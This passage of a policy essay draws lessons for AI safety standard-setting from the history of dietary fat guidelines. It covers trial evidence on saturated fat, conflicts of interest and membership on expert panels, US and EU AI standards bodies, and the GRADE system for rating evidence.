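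The government's first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, in 1980, were vaguer, telling people to "avoid too much fat, saturated fat, and cholesterol" without giving a number. In 1984 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health concluded that high blood cholesterol causes heart disease. The panel recommended both limits for everyone over the age of two, and advised people to increase their polyunsaturated fat to 10 per cent of energy. The 10 per cent limit on saturated fat entered the official guidelines in 1990. The guidelines are advisory, but they shape school lunches and federal food programmes, so many people eat according to them without having chosen to.

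In 1976, a working party of Britain's Royal College of Physicians and the British Cardiac Society recommended eating less saturated fat. In 1983, the National Advisory Committee on Nutritional Education recommended the same two limits as the Senate committee, citing "a strong consensus of opinion".

There was a practical reason to choose a number, because school menu planners need one. But the numbers were more exact than the evidence justified. No trial had shown that people who got 10 per cent of their energy from saturated fat had a lower death rate than people who got 12 or 15 per cent.

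### What the early trials could show

In *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines*, Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2015) asked what the committees would have found if they had pooled the available trials. They identified six trials from before 1983, with 2,467 participants, all men. Five enrolled only men who already had heart disease. Each pair of figures in the table gives the diet group first and the control group second.

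| Trial | Diet | Men | All deaths | Heart deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, 1965 | Added corn oil | 28 / 26 | 5 / 1 | 5 / 1 |
| Rose, 1965 | Added olive oil | 26 / 26 | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Research Committee, 1965 | 40 g of fat a day | 123 / 129 | 20 / 24 | 17 / 20 |
| Medical Research Council, 1968 | Soya-bean oil, many foods banned | 199 / 194 | 28 / 31 | 27 / 25 |
| Los Angeles Veterans, 1969 | Two-thirds of fat from vegetable oils | 424 / 422 | 174 / 177 | 41 / 50 |
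| Oslo, 1970 | 72% of fat from soya-bean oil | 206 / 206 | 101 / 108 | 79 / 94 |
| Sydney, 1978 | 10% of energy from saturated fat | 221 / 237 | 39 / 28 | 35 / 25 |
| Total | | 1,227 / 1,240 | 370 / 370 | 207 / 216 |

The risk ratio for death from any cause (the risk in the diet group divided by the risk in the control group) was 0.996, where 1 means no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.865 to 1.147. For deaths from heart disease the ratio was 0.989, with an interval from 0.784 to 1.247. The diets had no visible effect on deaths, even though average cholesterol, the measure doctors were watching, fell by 12.6 per cent in the diet groups and by only 6.5 per cent in the control groups.

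Harcombe and colleagues add that five of the six trials tested neither of the official limits. Only the Sydney researchers tried a diet with 10 per cent saturated fat, and more men died on it than in the control group. But they published in 1978, too late for the Senate committee. In the other five trials, there were 172 heart deaths among 1,006 men on the diets and 191 among 1,003 controls. That is about 10 per cent fewer, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 1977 the pooled trials would have given the committee only weak evidence of benefit, not enough to satisfy a drug regulator.

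It isn't clear whether the committees considered these trials. Neither the American nor the British document mentioned any of them, although the Senate committee reported data from a non-randomised study in Finnish mental hospitals. Williams believes that the experts knew the results, and that this was partly why they didn't advise people to replace all their saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. A published list of the studies the committees considered would have shown whether these trials were among them.

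Other nutrition researchers objected strongly to the 2015 review, mainly because it left out most of the evidence. Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, accepted that trials could not have justified the guidelines, but noted that the committees also had population studies. He thought the important question was whether all the evidence up to 2015 supported the advice. Nita Forouhi, an epidemiologist at Cambridge, warned that a government that insisted on randomised trials would still be waiting to recommend five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. Truswell also argued for considering the broader evidence, though he had sat on the 1976 working party and was defending his own advice.

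The trials were also poor tests of the hypothesis. In five of them, researchers mostly told men what to eat and hoped they would comply. Men who have had a heart attack often lose weight, stop smoking and exercise more, so the control groups improved too, which made any effect of the diet harder to detect. Drug trials are easier, as Williams explains in the University of Reading's *Expert comment* (2015), because they usually enrol patients who are likely to benefit. A diet trial in healthy people needs many more volunteers for many more years, and large numbers drop out.

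With so few deaths, even a well-run set of trials could have missed a useful effect. The confidence interval for heart deaths runs from a fifth fewer to a quarter more. The 2015 review therefore shows that the committees lacked trial evidence of benefit, which is a fair criticism, but it doesn't show that the advice was wrong. The review went further and called the decision to issue the advice "incomprehensible". The committees had good evidence about cholesterol and a reasonable theory. That could have justified cautious advice to people at high risk, but it was a much weaker basis for giving a whole population a numerical limit on total fat.

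### Who benefits, and what replaces the fat

Later reviews included more trials. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* describes a 2015 Cochrane analysis of 15 trials, which the World Health Organization used for its own advice. Reducing saturated fat cut cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by 17 per cent, with a confidence interval of 4 to 28 per cent, but had no significant effect on deaths. Astrup and colleagues object that the result for cardiovascular events in Cochrane's 2020 update was no longer statistically significant once the reviewers excluded trials that had failed to reduce participants' saturated fat intake.

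*Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, December 2025) pooled 17 randomised trials with 66,337 participants.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.96 | 0.88 to 1.06 |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 0.93 | 0.77 to 1.11 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 0.86 | 0.70 to 1.06 |
| Stroke, fatal or non-fatal | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.19 |
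| Non-fatal heart attack, when polyunsaturated fat replaced saturated fat | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.99 |

All the estimates favour eating less saturated fat, but only the last interval excludes the possibility of no effect. Steen and colleagues rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low to moderate.

They also converted the ratios into numbers of people. They counted a benefit as important only if at least 5 in 1,000 people avoided a fatal event over five years, or at least 10 in 1,000 avoided a non-fatal one. The benefit met that threshold for people at high cardiovascular risk but not for those at low risk. The People's Pharmacy's *Will Eating Saturated Fat Harm Your Health?* gives the high-risk figures as 6 fewer deaths and 12 fewer heart attacks per 1,000, and links the heart-attack figure to replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

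The difference comes from people's initial risk of death. A risk ratio of 0.96 means 4 per cent fewer deaths. If 150 people in a group of 1,000 would otherwise die within five years, the diet saves 6 of them, but if only 20 would die, it saves fewer than one.

A government may still care about the smaller benefit. Among 100 million low-risk adults, 0.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 would mean 80,000 fewer deaths over five years. So a doctor could tell a healthy patient not to worry much about butter while a health ministry tried to lower the national average intake. However, the interval also includes no benefit and slight harm, so the policy might not save any lives.

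Forouhi and Tom Sanders, an emeritus professor at King's College London, describe the review's limits in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*. Heart disease develops over decades, and Forouhi thinks five years may be too short to detect a benefit in low-risk people. By far the largest trial, the Women's Health Initiative, was designed to prevent breast cancer by cutting total fat. Its participants replaced fat mainly with carbohydrate and also ate less unsaturated fat, so it provides little evidence about swapping one fat for another. Sanders adds that most of the trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people got 18 to 20 per cent of their energy from saturated fat. They now get 11 to 13 per cent, so moving to 10 per cent is a much smaller change than the one the trials tested.

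What replaces saturated fat seems to matter at least as much as the reduction itself. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals*, 11 of the 17 trials replaced saturated fat mainly with polyunsaturated fat and four with carbohydrate. One used monounsaturated fat, the main type in olive oil. Yet the 1977 and 1983 committees based their numerical limits on what people should remove from their diets.

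The benefit of polyunsaturated fat is also disputed. Decades after the Sydney trial, researchers recovered its full data and found that the men who switched to polyunsaturated fat had died at a significantly higher rate. *The effect of replacing saturated fat with mostly n-6 polyunsaturated fat* attributes the benefits reported in earlier reviews to badly controlled trials, and concludes that the swap is unlikely to prevent heart disease. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* examined 32 reviews published between 2001 and 2025, most of which found no significant relationship between saturated fat and cardiovascular outcomes. Many of these reviews pooled observational studies, in which people misreport what they eat. On balance, people at high risk probably benefit somewhat from replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated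 fat, but there is much less support for replacing it with carbohydrate.

### How the limits changed

Governments relaxed the limit on total fat first. British experts raised it to 35 per cent in 1991. The US guidelines kept a 30 per cent ceiling until 2005, when they adopted a range of 20 to 35 per cent, 28 years after the Senate report. In 2015 they dropped the limit of 300 milligrams of dietary cholesterol a day. A Department of Agriculture review for the 2020 edition found insufficient evidence that dietary cholesterol affects blood cholesterol, but that edition still described healthy diets as "lower in cholesterol".

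Every revision kept the 10 per cent limit on saturated fat. The committee that advised on the 2020 edition called the evidence for it "strong". Astrup and colleagues disagree. They note that the committee relied on observational studies for heart disease and deaths although trials existed, and that 25 of its 39 studies found either no harm from saturated fat or a lower risk. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, because counting studies can mislead when several small studies each miss an effect that appears once their results are combined.

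The 2025–2030 edition, which the US government published on 7 January 2026, keeps the advice that saturated fat should not exceed 10 per cent of energy but undermines it. Its new food pyramid places red meat, cheese and whole milk at or near the top, and it lists butter and beef tallow as options for cooking. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced that "we are ending the war on saturated fats", according to Undark's *Why It Still Makes Sense to Limit Saturated Fats* (2026). A week after publication, President Trump signed a law that lets schools serve whole milk, according to Perkins Coie's *2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans* (2026).

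Someone who follows the pictures could easily break the written rule. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams of saturated fat, nearly the whole allowance on a 2,000-kilocalorie diet. On the day the new edition was published, the American Heart Association welcomed much of it but feared that the advice on red meat would inadvertently lead people to exceed the limit (Howard, Dillinger and Luhby, 2026, *New US dietary guidelines urge less sugar, more protein*).

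### Did low-fat advice cause obesity?

Many critics believe that the advice caused harm. Iain Broom, a professor at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, argued in his reply to the 2015 review that people who cut down on fat ate more carbohydrate to make up the energy. He said this raised their insulin, a hormone that promotes the storage of body fat, and that a number of physicians blame the switch to carbohydrate for the obesity epidemic.

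Obesity among American adults rose from 15.0 per cent in 1976–1980 to 23.3 per cent in 1988–1994 and 30.9 per cent in 1999–2000. This appears to fit the timing of the low-fat advice, but Temple (2022), in *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA*, uses national health surveys to show that Americans never really adopted a low-fat diet. Between 1976–1980 and 1999–2000, fat fell from 36.7 to 32.3 per cent of men's energy intake and from 36.0 to 32.4 per cent of women's. They were also eating more food, so the amount of fat they ate stayed about the same or rose slightly. For it to stay the same, energy intake must have grown by roughly 14 per cent among men and 11 per cent among women.

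A different survey recorded a 14 per cent fall in fat intake between 1977–1978 and 1987–1988. Temple distrusts it because it also recorded people eating less overall while they were getting heavier. He adds that small changes in fat intake have little effect on weight in randomised trials.

Temple blames ultra-processed food, particularly sugary drinks. Americans' yearly intake of sugar and other caloric sweeteners rose from 124.6 pounds per person in 1978 to 154.1 pounds in 1997, or about 147 extra kilocalories a day. In a two-week trial, people allowed to eat as much as they liked consumed 508 more kilocalories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one. Temple labels his paper an opinion piece, and a two-week trial can't explain a trend of several decades, but his figures are strong evidence against the simple version of the claim.

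A weaker version of the claim may be right. The 1980 guidelines encouraged people to replace fat with whole grains, fruit and vegetables, but many ate more sugar instead. Williams, who defends the guidelines, calls the concern that sugar replaced saturated fat "justifiable". Low-fat labels may have made some sugary foods look healthy, though nobody has measured how much weight people gained as a result.

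Defenders of the advice sometimes reason from timing in the same way. Truswell observes that deaths from heart disease began to fall rapidly about seven years after experts first recommended eating less saturated fat, which they did in 1961 in the United States and in 1976 in Britain. Smoking and medical care also changed over those years, so the fall in heart deaths doesn't prove that the advice worked, any more than the rise in obesity proves that it failed.

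### Lessons for AI standards

Doctors track blood cholesterol as a surrogate measure because they can measure it within weeks and expect it to predict heart attacks. AI evaluators also rely on surrogates. They can't count the biological attacks a safeguard prevents, so they count the dangerous requests a model refuses or the hours a tester needs to get past its defences.

A surrogate that works for one intervention may fail for another. Cholesterol-lowering drugs reliably prevent heart attacks, but it is much less certain that cholesterol-lowering diets do. Similarly, a developer might reduce a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data or by teaching it to refuse. The two methods could produce the same score, but one might be easier to undo by retraining the model. Committees that base a requirement on a test score should therefore check, for each safeguard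 they accept, that a lower score means less real harm. They should also record which harm the score stands for, so that later researchers can tell when the score no longer predicts it.

The fat limits also set the same number for everyone, although a person with heart disease probably gains far more from the advice than a healthy 25-year-old does. AI standards based on computing power have the same weakness. Two models trained with equal computing power may pose very different risks if one runs on its developer's monitored servers and anyone can download the other. A single number is easy to check, so it is useful for deciding which models need closer study, but that does not justify imposing identical safeguards on all of them.

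Nutrition committees were slow to learn that people who give up one food eat something else. Similarly, users refused by a model with strong safeguards may switch to an open-weight model with weaker ones, and on cyber tasks such models are only months behind the frontier. Before a committee requires more refusals, it should find out what refused users do next. If most of them get the same help elsewhere, the requirement may look successful in the developer's own data but prevent very little harm.

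The comparison with AI is weaker on timing because AI systems change faster than food. Butter has hardly changed since 1977, so reviewers in 2025 could still learn from trials that began in the 1960s. The Americans took 28 years to correct their limit on total fat, and an AI limit left uncorrected for that long would outlast the systems it was written for.

AI researchers have one large advantage over nutritionists, because many of their trials are quick and inexpensive. Nutritionists can't take butter out of people's diets without their noticing, or control their meals for thirty years. A developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard thousands of times in a day, and can randomly assign users to one version or the other. The difficulty of running diet trials gave the Senate committee a reasonable excuse for issuing untested advice. AI standard-setters will often lack that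 excuse when the harm is common and limited, such as fraud. When the harm is catastrophic, they are worse off than the committee, because heart disease at least killed enough people every year for researchers to compare death rates.

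## Choosing who sits on the committee

When no trial can settle a question, committee members have to rely on their own judgement, and different members might decide differently. Membership therefore matters most when evidence is thin. For example, suppose nine people decide on a safety requirement by simple majority. Three work for companies that would have to follow it, and they always vote no. If strong evidence gives each of the other six a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, the requirement passes 89 per cent of the time. If the evidence is so weak that each of the six is as likely to vote no as yes, it passes 11 per cent of the time.

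If all nine members had been open-minded, the requirement would have passed 99.9 per cent of the time on the strong evidence and 50 per cent on the weak. The three company employees therefore lower its chances by about 11 percentage points on the strong evidence and 39 on the weak. The calculation leaves out the effect of members persuading one another, as they do on real committees.

Scott and Guyatt (2011), in *Clinical practice guidelines*, list sources of fixed opinions on medical panels besides money, including attachment to one's own research and the hope of promotion. They consider reluctance to reverse a strongly held belief the most entrenched, and think preconceptions do the most damage when the evidence is of low quality.

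A committee would need judgement even with better evidence. In *Developing clinical guidelines*, Raine, Sanderson and Black (2005) draw on the philosopher David Hume's point that nobody can derive what people ought to do from facts alone. A committee might know exactly how often a safeguard fails and still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

### Experiments with medical panels

*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) describes a test in England of how much a panel's make-up affects its advice. The researchers divided 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals into 16 groups, some mixed and some containing only GPs. The groups rated four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome.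 Only some groups received a systematic review of the research, and some were asked to assume realistic healthcare resources while others assumed ideal ones. Members rated each treatment privately, met to discuss their ratings, and then rated again.

The groups' judgements agreed with the research evidence in only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when a group had received the review and when the research matched what clinicians already believed. It was also more likely in the GP-only groups, which is evidence against the assumption that adding specialists makes a panel more accurate. The assumption about resources made no difference.

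The GP-only groups followed the research more closely than the mixed groups did, but Hutchings and colleagues found similar levels of disagreement within both kinds of group. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than other practitioners do. People whose work is subject to performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others are. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which characteristics matter apart from specialty, but they still prefer panels from several specialties because these can consider a wider range of opinions.

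If the same tendencies hold in AI, a company's safety researcher might overrate the kind of test she runs and underrate a requirement her employer would have to meet. This is a guess based on studies of doctors, though a fairly natural one.

Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, point out that we can know that a committee's composition matters without knowing which composition is best. The case for mixing disciplines rests mostly on logic. A varied panel is more likely to find all the relevant evidence and notice when a recommendation won't work in practice, and people are more willing to follow advice that their own profession helped write. They also cite research suggesting that a group's judgements become less reliable below about six members and improve little above about 12.

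They also report two reasons for caution about filling a panel with leading experts. Expert advice on treating heart attacks, in textbooks and major journals, often contradicted the pooled results of trials. In another study, review authors with more expertise held stronger opinions before they began, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. Knowing a field is evidently a different skill from weighing its evidence, so an AI panel needs members trained in reviewing evidence as well as machine learning researchers, security engineers and, for biological risks, people who have worked in a laboratory.

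Fretheim and colleagues found no studies of how a panel's composition affects public health recommendations. This gap matters because an AI standards committee is more like a public health panel, which advises a whole population, than like a panel on back pain.

### Ways of reaching a decision

An informal committee talks until somebody writes down what it seems to have agreed, which gives confident speakers and the chair a lot of influence. Raine and colleagues describe two formal alternatives. In the nominal group technique, about ten people state their views privately, discuss where they differ, and then state their views privately again. A Delphi survey replaces the meeting with two or more rounds of questionnaires. More people can take part and nobody can dominate, but members have less chance to clear up misunderstandings. The research organisation RAND combined the two by using a questionnaire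 for the first round and a meeting for the second.

Members might rate a proposed requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), with the median taken as the group's view. Raine and colleagues want panels to publish how closely members agreed as well as the overall result. Suppose all five members of one panel rate a requirement 7, while the five members of another rate it 9, 9, 7, 2 and 1. Both panels have a median of 7, but the average distance from the median, the measure of disagreement used in the English experiment, is 0 for the first and 3 for the second. A government should know that two members of the second panel thought the requirement was a mistake, and why.

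Formal methods can be slow. In 2005, England's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) took at least 18 months and up to 15 meetings to produce a guideline. In December 2025, the British government estimated that the length of the AI cyber tasks AISI measures was doubling every eight months. If that continued, the tasks would become almost five times as long in 18 months. Raine and colleagues propose three meetings, with specialists reviewing the evidence between the first and second and a larger group checking a sample of the ratings before the third. They had not yet tested whether the shorter process works as well, but a similar one would suit AI better.

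The decision rule also affects how much power a minority has. Under majority voting, the three company employees in the invented example would need two allies to block a requirement. If the committee had to be unanimous, any one of them could block it. Formal standards bodies usually work by consensus, which they define as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it gives a determined minority more power than majority voting would.

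### Conflicts of interest

Research on medical advice gives a rough idea of how much financial ties matter. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, reviewed 21 studies of advice about drugs and devices. The risk ratios in the table compare how often documents with and without financial conflicts made favourable recommendations.

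| Type of document | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 50 in every 100 documents without conflicts favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.26 would mean that 63 in every 100 documents with conflicts did. The interval runs from about 55 to 72. Only the combined estimate excludes the possibility of no effect, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance. In 15 of the 21 studies, the two sets of documents might have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. The estimates all point in the same direction, so financial ties probably make favourable advice more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

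There is even less evidence on other kinds of interest. In one study of 12 guidelines, those with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio (0.92 to 4.77) includes no difference. An AI committee could face a similar problem with members whose careers depend on a particular testing method, or on the belief that a risk is very large or very small.

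The usual remedy is to make members disclose their interests, but they often don't. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* reports that 53 per cent of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines had conflicts, but only one guideline included a disclosure statement. Even when members do disclose, it may not help much, since Scott and Guyatt note that readers may not adjust their view of a recommendation after learning of its authors' ties. Disclosure probably does more good before a panel starts work, when people can still object to a member.

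A stricter rule requires most members to be free of conflicts. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports that, of 41 organisations that said they required this, 25 had published a guideline in which most committee members disclosed ties to biomedical companies. Someone outside the organisation therefore needs to check that it follows its own rule.

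Scott and Guyatt would let people with conflicts of interest advise the panel, but not draft recommendations or review the draft. Members would sell any direct financial interest in companies that a recommendation might affect. Professional bodies would nominate candidates, and the guideline's sponsor would appoint members through an open application process with explicit selection criteria. These precautions are sensible, although in 2011 nobody had yet measured whether they changed what guidelines recommended.

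### Two panels on the American diet

Conflict-of-interest rules do little to limit whoever appoints the panel, as the 2025–2030 *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* illustrate. The US government had two groups of experts review the evidence for this edition. The first was a 20-person advisory committee, and one of its members described its work in *I advised the government on new dietary guidelines. Here’s what they ignored* (The Independent, 2026). Officials vetted the members, who spent two years on the review. The members wrote a protocol for each question before selecting studies and invited public comments at every step. The committee reported in December 2024.

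The Trump administration questioned the committee's recommendations and turned to other experts. Plant Based News' *US Doctors' Group Files Lawsuit Over ‘Industry-Influenced Dietary Guidelines’* (2026) reports that this second review took just three months. Its nine experts worked without a public protocol or the usual opportunities for comment. The edition published in January 2026 relied mainly on their review but drew some material from the first. Nutrition Insight's *Physicians Committee sues US government over food industry influence in dietary guidelines* summarises the first committee's recommendations, which were very different.

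| Subject | Advisory committee, December 2024 | Published guidelines, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | Give priority to beans, and eat more plant than animal protein | Eat protein at every meal, from varied sources that need not be lean |
| Dairy | Choose water before milk | Eat three servings a day, full-fat |
| Ultra-processed food | Solid research was limited when the committee reviewed it | Avoid it |

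The new edition also recommends 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight. For someone who weighs 70 kilograms, that is 84 to 112 grams, compared with 56 grams under the existing official nutrient recommendation. Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor who served on the 1995 guidelines committee, calls the protein advice unsubstantiated but the advice on ultra-processed food excellent (Nestle (2026), in *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*). The member of the first committee notes that evidence against ultra-processed food has grown stronger since the committee's review and also welcomes the new advice on it, so the second process was not worse in every respect.

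Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised a panel with no conflicts of interest. How far he fell short depends on who is counting:

- Callahan and Astor, in *Several of Kennedy’s dietary advisers have ties to meat and dairy interests*, counted grants and consulting work for the New York Times. Three of the nine had worked for or received grants from the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, and at least three had ties to dairy organisations. Two members were in both groups, so at least four had beef or dairy ties.
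- Merrill Goozner, a former editor of Modern Healthcare, counted six in The National Memo's *RFK's Nutrition Guidelines Advisory Board Rife With Conflicts Of Interest*. He included any company with a stake in the guidelines, such as makers of infant formula and a firm that promotes ketogenic diets.
- The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a group that promotes plant-based diets, counts eight in its lawsuit against the government. It includes ties to the egg, pork and low-carbohydrate diet industries as well as beef and dairy.

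The first two counts are compatible, because Goozner used a wider definition. The third comes from a litigant that has its own view of what people should eat. To tell whether the second panel was more conflicted than the first, one would have to apply the same definition to both.

The government rejects the criticism. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, told Callahan and Astor that the guidelines had gone through "rigorous scientific review and independent oversight". The experts did not write the guidelines. Unlike in earlier editions, the accompanying scientific report listed their ties, and Nestle commended the authors for this. But the disclosure came out with the finished guidelines, too late for anyone to object to a member.

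Industry ties may not explain why the advice changed. The second group also worked faster, under different rules and for a different administration. Lindsey Smith Taillie, a nutrition professor at the University of North Carolina, thinks the administration seems to have "handpicked" scientists who were likely to support its conclusions. An official could do that with nine people who had never received industry money. More than 200 doctors and nutrition researchers wrote in an open letter in March 2026 that most of the second group's evidence reviews were narrative reviews, without systematic methods, and that one person had largely written them. If so, the balance among the other members hardly mattered.

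The Physicians Committee sued on 19 August 2026 in the federal district court in Washington under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which bars the appointing authority and special interests from inappropriately influencing an advisory committee. The group wants the court to order the government to withdraw the guidelines and stop using them. Its claims were still only allegations when Wallace (2026) reported on them on 4 September in *Physicians group sues USDA, HHS over Dietary Guidelines*, and no ruling has come to light since. A ruling would concern how the government obtained its advice, so even a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't show that the advice was wrong.

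### Who writes the European standards

The EU combined independent drafters with wide consultation to write its code of practice on general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and other participants could comment on the drafts. Companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, since they would have to follow the code.

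This arrangement kept companies from writing the draft, but the drafters still had opinions of their own. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work on technical safeguards, had warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair, had co-written the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Choosing people known to disagree is probably a better protection than looking for experts who have never taken a position.

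JTC 21 is the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send delegations and cast the votes. The delegates include people from companies, consultancies, universities and public bodies. Groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses at European level can take part in discussions but have no vote.

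Committee members' employers usually pay for their time, and drafting a standard can take years of meetings. A large technology company can spare an engineer for that, while a consumer group may have one person covering several committees. So companies can end up with much of the influence even if the rules give them no privileges. Paying independent experts to attend would do more to correct this than just inviting them.

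### CAISSI and Executive Order 14409

CAISSI, the main American body for AI standards, had no permanent head in November 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job alongside his own. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

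Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. The account of the centre's reporting line comes from two unnamed sources, but there are other signs of political control. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

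The director who lasted only days was a former Anthropic researcher. Some officials thought the White House removed him because of its feud with that company. A conflict-of-interest rule might have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic's models and let him do the rest of the job. The centre lost his expertise over a political quarrel, and his successors now had a reason to be careful about whom they upset.

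The range of people with a say in the centre's work has narrowed too. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, was supposed to work with academics and civil society as well as companies. Serena Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, attended the November 2023 workshop where NIST began setting it up. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), she writes that a proposed working group on society and technology later became one on safety and security, which she saw as an early sign that discrimination and other harms to the public would get less attention. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute and made it industry's "primary point of contact".

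Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, raises the further question of whether the people who set a standard should also judge who meets it. The order creates a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model is first released to "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models have reached it.

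An official in this position can correct a badly placed threshold quickly, and may need secrecy to avoid telling attackers what to look for. But if the test measures the wrong thing, nobody outside has the information to notice. The official could also interpret the threshold more strictly for one company than for another, and the company treated more strictly would find it hard to prove.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal would help catch technical errors, but the centres work under contracts with the Department of Defense, to which the NSA also belongs, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The British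 select committee's plan for a separate regulator divides the work more thoroughly.

### Should AI companies have a vote?

Companies have a financial interest in how demanding a standard is. A developer might want a weak requirement, or a strict one that it already meets and its smaller rivals don't. The medical research somewhat supports the concern that such interests affect advice, and the studies of performance criteria suggest that people tend to be critical of rules that apply to their own work.

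The main objection to excluding AI companies is that they hold the expertise. Their staff know how the newest models behave during training, which safeguards slow a system down and which tests a model can recognise as tests. A committee without them might set requirements that are impossible to meet, or that look strict but are easy to get round. People may also be right when they criticise rules they have to follow. A ban on anyone with industry ties would exclude many academics too, since AI companies fund so much of the field.

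This is a good argument for hearing from companies, but it doesn't show that they need a vote. Fretheim and colleagues describe how NICE let experts join fully in a guideline group's discussions but not vote or help decide the final wording. An AI committee could do the same with company engineers, and ask them to submit their objections in writing, with supporting data, for other specialists to check. Voting members could include academics without current company funding, staff of government institutes, and security engineers from other industries.

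Companies may share less data if they have no vote. A committee that relies on companies to volunteer data might have to accept some of their people as voting members. It should then keep them well short of a majority and publish how they voted. A committee with legal powers to demand the data would not need this compromise. Still, an engineer's expertise gives her no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk the public should bear.

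## Grading weak evidence and saying how strong a recommendation is

A well-chosen committee can still mislead people if it states a guess as firmly as a tested finding. The early limits on dietary fat reached the public as numbers with no grade for the evidence behind them. Most health guideline panels now try to prevent this with the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A working group of clinicians, researchers and public health officers began developing it in 2000, and over 110 guideline organisations have endorsed it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*.

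A panel that uses GRADE rates its confidence in the estimated effects and separately decides how strong its recommendation should be. The strength depends partly on that confidence, but a panel can make a weak recommendation when it is sure of an effect, or a strong one when it is unsure.

### How GRADE works

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes a process that begins with a precise question, in which the panel names the people concerned, the action, the alternative and the outcomes. "Is saturated fat harmful?" is too vague, but a trial can test whether adults at high risk of heart disease have fewer heart attacks if they replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat than if they keep their usual diet.

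The panel then lists the outcomes that matter to the people affected, and marks each as critical or as important but not critical. In the fat example, deaths and heart attacks would be critical. Cholesterol would count only as indirect evidence about them, since people don't feel their cholesterol level. Reviewers search systematically for relevant studies and produce an estimate for each outcome, with an interval that shows how far off it could be.

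Next, the panel rates its certainty about each estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means that the true effect is very probably close to the estimate, and very low certainty means that it is probably a long way off. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. A serious problem of any of the following kinds usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one lowers it by two:

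- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the study in a way that could distort the result.
- **Imprecision:** there were few events, or the interval is wide.
- **Inconsistency:** studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
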